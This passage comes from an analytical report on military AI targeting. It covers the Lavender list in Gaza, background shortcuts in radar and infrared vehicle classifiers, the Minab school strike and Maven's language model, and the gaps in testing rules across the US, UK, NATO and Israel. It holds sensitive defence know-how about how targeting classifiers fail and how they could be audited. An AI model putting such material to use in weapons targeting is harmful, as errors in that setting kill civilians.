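The available numbers support his point about the limits of accuracy. The Times of Israel reports that senior Israeli officers estimate two to three civilian deaths for every dead operative, which would mean about 50,000 civilians among the 73,000 people killed. If the army had killed all 3,700 wrongly marked people, and all were civilians, they would make up about 7% of the civilian deaths. Relatives killed with them would add to that share, but many strikes had nothing to do with Lavender, and strikes on correctly identified men at home killed relatives too. Those deaths resulted from decisions to attack junior militants at all, to attack them in their houses, and to accept so many other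 deaths for each one.

Still, the effects of the policy and the classifier are hard to separate. The army could not have carried out a policy of bombing junior militants at home on this scale without a list of tens of thousands of names. The demand for targets could also have made the list less accurate, because a lower threshold brings in weaker matches. One source told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. That decision could have increased the number of wrongly listed people who were attacked, without any change in the model.

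### What would settle the dispute

Most of the disagreement about Lavender is over how people tested and used it, so publishing its code would not settle much. Ordinary records of that testing and use would be more useful, and the army could show them to an independent auditor with a security clearance without making them public.

| Open question | Records or tests that would answer it |
|---|---|
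| What did 90% mean? | The sample's size, date and threshold, and the written definition of a correct match |
| Did the checkers share the model's evidence? | Their instructions and the files they opened, followed by a second check of the same names against independent sources |
| Did Lavender learn a shortcut? | Its scores for militants identified without surveillance, for example from captured membership records, and for civilians with similar habits |
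| Did officers examine junior suspects individually? | Logs of the time spent on each name, and the number rejected at each stage with the reason |
| How many people died because of a wrong name? | Strike records linked to the names on the list, and what the army later learned about the dead |

Some of the records in the last row should already exist, because the military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents from the war, including cases of unintended civilian deaths. Testing for a shortcut would take new work, and captured membership records may be incomplete or out of date. An auditor would also need to sample people with low scores to find militants whom Lavender missed.

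## Whether newer data and pretrained networks remove the shortcut, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can test radar classifiers for shortcuts using public images, which they cannot do with Lavender. Until recently most of those images came from MSTAR, whose military vehicles all stand on grass. In 2025 researchers gained a larger and more varied set, ATRNet-STAR. They also had SARATR-X, a network trained on many kinds of radar image before it learned to identify vehicles. Either might have reduced how much classifiers relied on the ground under a vehicle. In the main test of this, Mousa Shaya's preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the networks could still identify most vehicles in familiar scenes from the ground alone.

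### Forty vehicles in five places

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly two years of work led by China's National University of Defense Technology. A drone flew a radar around vehicles of 40 civilian models, including cars, buses and lorries, in five scenes: a city, a factory, a woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The radar imaged them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The published total of 194,324 includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

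The team wanted to avoid what it calls MSTAR's "pseudo-correlation between target and background". If the same lorry appears on sandstone, in a factory yard and on a city street, it is not associated with any single background. The team also placed the vehicles off-centre in the image chips so that a classifier could not rely on a fixed target position.

But using five scenes breaks the link between vehicle and background only if the vehicles change places within each scene. If every vehicle stays on its own patch of ground, a classifier can memorise five patches per vehicle instead of one. Liu and colleagues moved vehicles around in the city and factory scenes, but not often, because of the time and cost. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle models appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes, so a classifier that recognises either kind of ground can rule out the other 29.

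Another weakness of the standard test on ATRNet-STAR is that its training set may contain other versions of the test images. The test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing. The radar recorded four versions of each view, which show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction but differ in polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves sent and received. If the split treated each version separately, a test image had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of having at least one of the other three in the training set. The best networks score about 96% on this test.

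In a harder test, the networks are trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in the city, factory and woodland. Networks using ordinary greyscale images scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. The best of them, HDANet, had learned to outline the vehicle as an extra task, although it came only fifth of ten on the random split. Liu and colleagues blamed background clutter for much of the drop. But trees and buildings also hide parts of the vehicles and add their own echoes, so the test could not show how much of the drop came from a shortcut.

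### A network trained on radar images

Many radar classifiers start from weights trained on photographs because labelled radar images are scarce. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an alternative by training a network on about 180,000 radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets from 14 public collections. They hid parts of each image and trained the network to predict features of the hidden parts from the rest, which needs no labels. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller labelled set for a particular task.

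A network pretrained to predict hidden parts of radar images may still depend on background after it is fine-tuned to name vehicles. There were good reasons to expect less dependence, because the pretraining images covered many sensors and kinds of scene and had no labels linking a patch of ground to a vehicle's name. But much of a radar image is ground, so the network must learn a lot about ground to predict the hidden parts well. Fine-tuning then adds the vehicle names, which may be predictable from the ground in the fine-tuning images.

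The official ATRNet-STAR results already suggested that the benefit of radar pretraining was uneven. On the random split, SARATR-X scored 96.4%, while HiViT, the same type of network without the radar pretraining, scored 86.8%. In the new scenes the gain was much smaller, from 15.8% to 19.5%, and in the woodland SARATR-X did slightly worse than HiViT.

### Removing the vehicle

Shaya placed a square of fixed size over every vehicle and prepared four versions of the data: the whole images, the images with the square blacked out, the images with everything outside the square blacked out, and the position of the square alone, with no radar image. Shaya trained and tested a separate network on each version, whereas in Belloni's work blacked-out areas appeared only in the test. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on photographs.

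Contrast adjustment used only the visible pixels, so the vehicle's brightness did not affect the ground around it. Each figure below is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

| Images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Position of the square only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | Not tested (vehicles centred) | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

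On MSTAR, the 73.3% comes from a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, left after a 96-by-96-pixel square removed the rest of the image. A smaller 64-by-64-pixel square gave 74.9%, so the cue extends well beyond the ground next to the vehicle. An earlier network trained on clutter alone scored just over 40%.

The cue must also be more specific than the collection site. A table in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 under one collection and the other seven vehicles under another. A classifier that could only tell the two collections apart would identify the vehicle correctly about one time in five. Reaching 73% requires a cue that differs from vehicle to vehicle, such as the individual patch of ground or its brightness. The collection details that might explain the cue are not public.

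On ATRNet-STAR, the network identified 63.3% of vehicles from the ground alone, 25 times the rate expected by chance. The position of the square explains little of this, since position alone gave only 5.2%. The near-copies in the random split may explain more. Shaya trained on at most 800 images per vehicle, which is partly why the whole-image score is lower than the official 96.0% for the same family of network. If those images were chosen at random, about two-thirds of the test images still had another version of the same view in training. The 63.3% is therefore a fair measure of how well a network can identify vehicles from the ground in this benchmark, but it may overstate how well the ground would identify a vehicle on a separate flight over the same site.

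In the last control, showing only the square around the vehicle lowered the score by 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 on ATRNet-STAR. This supports a milder reading, that the vehicle is enough for a high score under unchanged conditions and a network that can identify the ground does not necessarily need to. In the "vehicle only" ATRNet-STAR images, however, the square measured 80 by 80 pixels and the typical vehicle's box 45 by 45, so more than two-thirds of the visible area was still ground and shadow. The evidence is stronger on MSTAR, where Heiligers and Huizing had also found a high score with the vehicle cut out along its outline.

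### When the scene changes

These controls, like the earlier test on clutter alone, do not show whether a network trained on whole images depends on the ground. The scene-change test gives better evidence. Shaya repeated the controls on the official split, training on sandstone and bare soil.

| Input | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
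| Vehicle removed | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better when it was never shown the wider background, by 8 points overall and with gains in the factory, the city and the woodland separately. The background would not have hurt a network that ignored it. The simplest explanation is that the network trained on whole images had learned to use the background, and unfamiliar backgrounds led it to wrong answers.

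This measures only part of the interference that Liu and colleagues suspected, although Shaya presents it as a direct measurement. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the familiar and the new scenes when the whole image was visible, and by 64 points when only the square around the vehicle was visible, so most of the loss remained without the wider background. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground left inside the square, and some from trees, walls and shadows that change the vehicle's own radar image. A tighter outline would help to separate these causes. Pasting the vehicles onto new ground would also help, as Peng and colleagues did with MSTAR, where nothing hides the vehicle.

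Another 2026 paper, *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, does not confirm the drop, although it gives an accuracy of 93% on MSTAR and 41% on what it calls ATRNet-STAR. The 41% cannot count as a result on the Chinese images because it is for tanks and other military vehicles from MSTAR, none of which are among the 40 civilian models, and the paper cites a 2020 American report as the origin of the data. The two tests also cover different sets of vehicles.

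### Does radar pretraining help?

Shaya then gave SARATR-X the same tests as ConvNeXt.

| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, vehicle removed | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, vehicle removed | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

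With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt on both sets of images, in all three runs. Their whole-image scores were almost the same, so a buyer comparing only the usual benchmark figures would have missed this difference. The preprint suggests, but does not test, that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images may have made SARATR-X good at recognising the texture of terrain.

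The preprint also concludes that SARATR-X "leans on the background more", which is more than the experiment shows. A higher score without the vehicle does not show how much SARATR-X relies on the background when the vehicle is present. In the new scenes, hiding the wider background raised the two models' accuracy by similar amounts, 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the radar images, because the two networks differ in design and SARATR-X received enlarged images. A cleaner test would compare SARATR-X with a HiViT pretrained only on photographs, with everything else the same. The ranking in new scenes depends partly on how developers train the networks, since SARATR-X leads ConvNeXt by 19.5% to 16.5% in the official benchmark. Both sets of results show that pretraining on radar images did not come close to solving either test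 of new scenes.

These findings come from one author's preprint, which tested one main network and one radar-pretrained network. Three runs show that the differences are not accidents of training, but not whether another collection of vehicles would give the same result. The code is public, and Shaya says that Anthropic's Claude helped write it and draft the text. A military system may combine several images of a vehicle or use the phase of the echo, which these tests discarded, and its developers may have better training data. Results on civilian vehicles in public image chips are not enough to tell whether its shortcut would be milder or worse.

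### Gaps in viewing angle

The preprint's other experiments concern the depression angle. A military recognition system usually compares an image with a library of known vehicles, and few libraries contain every vehicle at every angle. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles and tested them on the remaining angles. Every network received 230 images per vehicle regardless of the number of angles, so differences in score could not come from the amount of data.

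Accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle. Networks trained at one angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle, but average accuracy fell to 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Covering more angles with the same number of images did not help. At a test angle of 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. Adding images from 15° instead of 60° reduced the score to 63.9%, because they replaced more useful ones. The result might be different with many more images at every angle.

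Networks trained at other angles did worst at 60°, the steepest view, where even those trained at 45° scored only 41.6%. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. Shadow length, however, changes most at shallow angles. On flat ground, a vehicle's shadow is 3.7 times its height at 15°, 1.7 times at 30°, 1.0 at 45° and 0.6 at 60°. Layover fits the explanation better. The top of a vehicle is closer to the radar than its base, so the echo from the top returns earlier and appears shifted towards the radar. The shift is the height multiplied by the tangent of the angle, or 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7 times the height at the same four angles.

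These losses come from ordinary distribution shift, since the vehicle itself looks different. The Air Force's missile-finding program may have failed for the same reason when its view changed from oblique to almost overhead.

### How a partial library turns the angle into a cue

A shortcut appears when the library is complete for most vehicles but not for all. In this experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicles each had 115 training images at each of two angles. The other ten each had all 230 images at the first angle. Shaya tested the networks at the second angle and ran the experiment four times, so that each vehicle was once among the ten without second-angle training images.

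| Training angle of the missing vehicles → test angle | Accuracy if no vehicle has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the missing ten | Accuracy on the other 30 | Missing vehicles' images given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At a gap of 45°, adding 60° training images of other vehicles cut the network's accuracy by more than half on a vehicle it had seen only at 15°. The added images contain no false information about the ten vehicles missing at 60°, but they all show the 30 library vehicles. The missing ten make up 40% of the training images at 15° and none at 60°. The general look of a 60° image, such as its short shadows and strong layover, therefore perfectly predicts in training that the vehicle is one of the 30, and the network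 applies that rule to images of the ten.

The wrong answers support this explanation. If errors were spread evenly across the 39 other vehicles, 77% would fall on the 30. The actual share was 84% at a 15° gap, 96% at 30°, and 98% at 45°. As the gap grew, the network almost stopped confusing the missing vehicles with one another, even though it had seen all of them at the same angle.

A user who tested such a system only on the library vehicles would see 68.6% accuracy at 60° and no sign of the problem. An army can record its own vehicles from every side but may have an enemy's from only a few. In that case, the likely mistake at a new angle is to identify an enemy vehicle as a friendly one. If a library covered enemy vehicles in detail but left out civilian ones, the system could identify a civilian vehicle as an enemy one.

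### Sending doubtful images to an analyst

The classifier has no built-in way to report that its library is incomplete. The preprint calls the classifier's mistakes "confident", but it reports only the names the network chose, not confidence scores. It proposes a check based on the depression angle, which the sensor already records. For each candidate vehicle, software would calculate the difference between that angle and the closest angle in the vehicle's training images. If the difference is large, the system would pass the image to an analyst.

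The rule has to cover all 40 vehicles, including those the network did not choose. If the software checked only the chosen vehicle, it would miss nearly all the errors in the last row of the table, because the wrongly chosen vehicle has images at 60° and its gap is zero. But checking all 40 makes the system defer more often. If ten of them lack images at 60° and any of the ten might be present, the system should defer on every image at 60°, including those of the other 30 vehicles.

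A commander might accept a compromise in which the system defers to an analyst only when it has no reference images, at the angle in question, of a vehicle that is likely to be in the area or that nobody should attack by mistake. Shaya did not test this rule, choose a threshold or measure how much work it would create. The rule also cannot help with a vehicle that is missing from the library. The analyst may have no reference images at that angle either, so the second look may still give a wrong answer.

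### Infrared and drone video

Tests with other sensors show similar drops, but they lack the controls that would identify a shortcut. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on US Army infrared video of four vehicles in a desert, filmed from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. Its mean average precision, a score lowered by both false and missed detections, was 99.6% on other frames from the same distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres.

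The figure is high because a test frame may be almost identical to one in the training set. The vehicles drove in circles at about 16 kilometres an hour while the camera recorded 30 frames a second, so a vehicle moved only 15 centimetres between frames.

Safdar and colleagues suggest smaller targets, lost detail and different clutter as causes of the fall at 3 kilometres. Size alone seems too weak an explanation, because a vehicle at 3 kilometres looks about 17% smaller than at 2.5, and the training images were randomly enlarged or shrunk by up to 30%. The detector may have depended on the ground at the training distances, but real distance also blurs a vehicle in ways that shrinking an image may not reproduce. Erasing the vehicles from the original footage and running the detector again would be a simple test for a background cue.

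Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* that the effect of shortcut learning on finding small moving objects in infrared video "remains largely unexplored". They worry that a detector with a direct connection to fine image detail will memorise simple patterns, so they kept the connection but stopped the training signal from passing back through it to the network's early layers. On one data set, adding an ordinary connection raised the detector's score from 71.6 to 81.4, and blocking the signal raised it to 82.9. The second gain is consistent with their theory but small, and a better score by itself does not show that the detector had been using a shortcut.

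*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest recent test on drone video. It ran eight families of public detectors on 80 videos from STORE, a European defence project. The videos were unpublished, so no public model could have trained on them. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. The best reached an average precision of just under 30%. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial views but worsened them on ground views.

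Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military training data are still crucial. Their results do not show which features the detectors used, and the aerial and ground-level views are hard to compare because the terrain and weather also differed. All the aerial videos came from a site in France and all the ground-level ones from a site in Norway. A detector trained on these videos could learn to treat the Norwegian landscape as a sign of a ground-level camera.

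### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text, and can name objects without training on a particular military data set. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2025) hope that this breadth will help with unknown terrain and new types of vehicle. They pair the models with a separate detector because the models are poor at locating objects. A model that has never trained on a military data set cannot have learned that data set's accidental links between vehicle and ground, but it may have learned other accidental links from the internet.

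General knowledge from pretraining can fail on radar images. In *SARLANG-1M* (2025), the small open model LLaVA-1.5 described a radar image of an industrial site as "a night scene" and its storage tanks as "bright lights", which would be reasonable for a dark photograph with bright spots. Fine-tuning on radar images corrected the description, but it also brings back the risk of learning whatever accompanies the objects in the new images.

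Accuracy can also vary a lot on ordinary video. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified 81% of the images correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. They attribute the difference to video quality.

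They mainly aimed to use such models to find the systematic errors of other classifiers. The method converts each test image into a list of numbers representing its content, then subtracts the average for all images of the same vehicle type. Ideally this removes the vehicle and leaves its surroundings. Software groups the remainders, and a second model describes what the images in each group have in common. If one group, say vehicles in snow, contains most of the errors, the tester knows what to investigate. On photographs of dogs, the method found flaws the researchers had deliberately added, such as artificial snow or blur. On military images it grouped vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped.

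If an image's numbers are roughly the sum of a part for the vehicle and a part for the ground, the subtraction would be least able to reveal the background in data where the background best predicts the vehicle. When tanks appear on many kinds of ground, subtracting the tank average leaves the difference between an image's ground and the usual mixture. But if every tank stands on gravel, the average includes the gravel, so the subtraction removes it along with the tank. Alblas and colleagues expected more varied surroundings to give better groups. They do not consider the method ready for fully automated testing, but think it could speed up the work of people who now inspect a classifier's errors one image at a time.

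## The Minab strike and official testing rules, 2023 to 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

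The evidence so far points mainly to an uncorrected database entry as the reason the school was struck. Many people suspected that AI had chosen the school because American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, which by then included a large language model.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the IRGC's naval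 installation remained less than 100 yards away. The title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates that the school was also easy to find online.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS.

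Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts prompting users to re-verify old information, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites until last. This order makes sense for targets that move often, such as missile launchers, but it can leave records out of date when a building's use changes.

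Two of CNN's sources said the decision to proceed contributed directly to the school strike. Straight Arrow News, summarising the same CNN report, writes that commanders approved the target after disregarding warnings that the intelligence about the site was years out of date.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the walls and the playground. Either the military's images were older than reported, or they lacked detail, or the people who looked at them did not recognise a school.

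US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether this review included vetting. In American practice, vetting is an optional step in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

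Centcom's civilian-harm team did not review the site either. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Officials involved in the inquiry do not know whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

### What Maven and the language model did

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan strikes. Before the war, the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the software cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

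The language model was Anthropic's Claude, which became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a combined system that can list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's job more narrowly, as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts covers what, if anything, the model produced about Minab.

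Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably already on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. If so, the language model did not discover the target, but the combined system may still have helped move it up the list.

People then reviewed the target. The New Indian Express reported that confidence in its military classification stayed high at every stage. As with the checks reported in Gaza, a second or third reviewer adds little protection if all the reviewers start from the same file.

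### An outdated record

People had classified the Minab site as military years earlier, when the building was part of a military compound. If software read that outdated database entry and ranked the site highly, it would have processed a false input correctly, without relying on a learned shortcut. Correcting that one database field might have helped, but retraining the software on more varied images would not have.

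No public account of the Minab strike describes a vision model examining a recent image and labelling the school as military. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry was considering human failure, an AI-assisted mapping system or a combination of the two, and that officials called an AI error unlikely. A learned shortcut is possible, but no evidence currently supports it. Buildings near bases are often military, so a model that learned to rely on surroundings could have mislabelled the school because of the naval base next door.

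An Air Force Times article that discusses Minab also cites Maven's known weakness at recognising objects. That weakness concerns finding objects such as tanks in images, but the Minab target was a fixed site that the military had recorded long before the strike, so the weakness is not evidence of shortcut learning in the Minab strike.

The language model could also have contributed if it summarised a long target file and left out the date or the warning. Reviewers would then have seen an old claim presented as a current one. A test for background cues would not detect this kind of omission. This explanation is hypothetical, since nobody has published the summaries.

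### Whether automation would have helped

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that they blame the analysts who compile target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare satellite images and search public information on a scale that people can't match. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also calls faulty historical data a human error, but warns that the speed of these systems may drive people's decisions instead of supporting them.

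Software could plausibly have found the school, but the main difficulty was getting information about it into the target database. An analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier, and that information never reached the database. Software that searched only there would have missed the analyst's note too.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function's error rates are not public, and it could also learn a shortcut. If developers trained it mainly on schools with websites and painted playgrounds, it might rely on those features and overlook a village school that had neither. A fair test would include civilian sites with little public information about them and count how many real military sites the function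 flagged by mistake.

Critics put more weight on speed and reliance on Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

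The warnings that CNN described partly support the critics. If the platform already showed commanders a warning that their information was old, another automatic flag would have helped only if someone had to resolve it before the strike. Resolving such flags need not take long. In a hypothetical case where 300 of 1,000 targets have a warning and an analyst needs half an hour to check each one, the work would take 150 hours, or six hours for a team of 25.

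Speed does not fully explain why people missed the error. Analysts had years of peace in which to correct the entry, and repeated reviews left it unchanged. A slower campaign would have given people another chance to find the error, but they had already missed several. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, shares part of each view. He told Albergotti that people may rely too heavily on machine outputs, and The Decoder reports that he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

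### The unreleased report

Almost everything known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Centcom received the findings of a further investigation in April, according to a CNN article in Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the usual intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

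Also in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in this strike and another on the same day. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

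No official findings had appeared by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after completion, so the clock would not start while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as unfinished.

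### Telling causes apart after a strike

Outside observers may be unable to tell whether a mistaken strike resulted from an outdated record, a learned shortcut or a careless review. Investigators can distinguish these causes if the military has kept the right records.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Model and software versions | Whether investigators are testing the system that was in use on the day |
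| Input data, including image dates and documents | Whether the system received false or outdated information |
| Score, rank and threshold | Whether software proposed the target, and how far it was from being left out |
| Features or image regions behind the score | Whether the model responded to the object or to something near it |
| Database history | Who classified the site, when, and which corrections never arrived |
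| Reviewers' actions | Which files and warnings people opened, how long they took, and what they rejected |

Investigators of the Minab strike would start with the database history, because the main public explanation depends on it. If the database listed the site as an "IRGC facility" before any model processed it, no model created the error. Investigators would then use the log of reviewers' actions to find out whether anyone saw the warning and who decided to proceed.

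Records of image regions need more caution because heat maps can mislead, as the work on radar classifiers showed. Investigators should therefore also change the input and run the system again. The table below gives the results they could expect from a system that scores sites using both a database record and an image.

| Change to the saved input | If the score came from the outdated record | If the score came from an image shortcut |
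|---|---|---|
| Change the record to "school" and keep the image | The score falls sharply | The score stays high |
| Keep the record and erase the naval base from the image | The score barely changes | The score falls |
| Delete the record's category and paste another school beside the base | The score is low | The score is high |

Both causes may operate together, in which case each change would lower the score partway. A language model may also give different answers to the same input, so investigators would need to repeat each run many times and compare how often the model recommended the site.

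Such tests are possible only if someone has preserved the old model. This is a concern for Maven because the government has since barred Anthropic from serving the military and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Rerunning the February files with a newer model would test only the newer model, and the results could wrongly clear or blame the old one.

A strike on a person would also require recorded evidence of the person's status from a source other than the surveillance used to produce the score. Investigators can check a building's use afterwards from images or a visit, but they may never be able to tell from phone records whether someone who was killed was a fighter.

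### American rules

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Changes to the system or its operating environment may require further testing.

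The directive applies to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that resemble Maven's, such as cueing potential targets to operators and ranking selected ones, but only as functions of a weapon system. The directive therefore does not clearly cover separate decision-support tools, even when they influence who or what gets attacked. One example is a planning platform that recommends a site, which people then attack with an ordinary cruise missile.

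American law defines operational testing as field testing of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions. Pentagon manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, and a guidebook from February 2025 gives advice on testing during development. These documents matter most for programmes that the Pentagon's operational test office oversees. It is not publicly known whether Maven's language model went through such a test before the war, or what the result was.

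In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The armed services run most tests themselves, while the office approves their test plans, observes the testing, and reports to Congress independently of the officials who buy the systems. With fewer people it can examine fewer plans closely, so it may miss flaws such as an unsuitable test set. There is no evidence that the cut affected the testing of Maven.

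### British, NATO and Israeli rules

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a British Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, has a wider scope than the American directive. It applies to AI across British defence, including software that only advises people, and requires teams to assess risks and plan how they will verify a system. Its requirements are general, and teams decide which tests suit a particular model.

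In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle calls for testing systems within well-defined uses throughout their lives, but it does not specify any test. The principle applies to the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025, which is closely related to the tool used against Iran.

Israel has published no comparable rule for testing systems such as Lavender or the Gospel. The internal directives that the Israeli military cites in its defence are not public, and neither is the method behind the reported sample check of Lavender.

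The table covers published requirements. Classified test plans may go further.

| Rule | Covers decision-support tools? | Tests with the target or background removed | Tests in new locations | Independent check of a person's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not clearly | Not specified | Realistic environments, but not necessarily new ones | Not specified |
| US operational testing rules | Yes, for programmes under oversight | Not specified | Realistic conditions, but not necessarily new ones | Not specified |
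| British JSP 936 | Yes | Not specified | Left to each project's test plan | Not specified |
| NATO principles | Yes | Not specified | Testing within the defined use | Not specified |
| Israeli directives, as the military describes them | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Analysts must examine each case; the evidence they must use is not public |

A requirement to test under realistic conditions is weaker than a requirement to test under new ones. A test on a desert range with real vehicles, heat and dust is realistic, but a classifier could still pass it by recognising the ground if its training images came from the same range.

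Additional Protocol I, a law-of-war treaty, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, whatever tools they use. In case of doubt, they must presume that a school is not in military use. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This duty applies to the decision to attack and does not specify how to test software. An army could therefore meet every rule in the table and still breach the duty by bombing a site whose record it knew to be years old.
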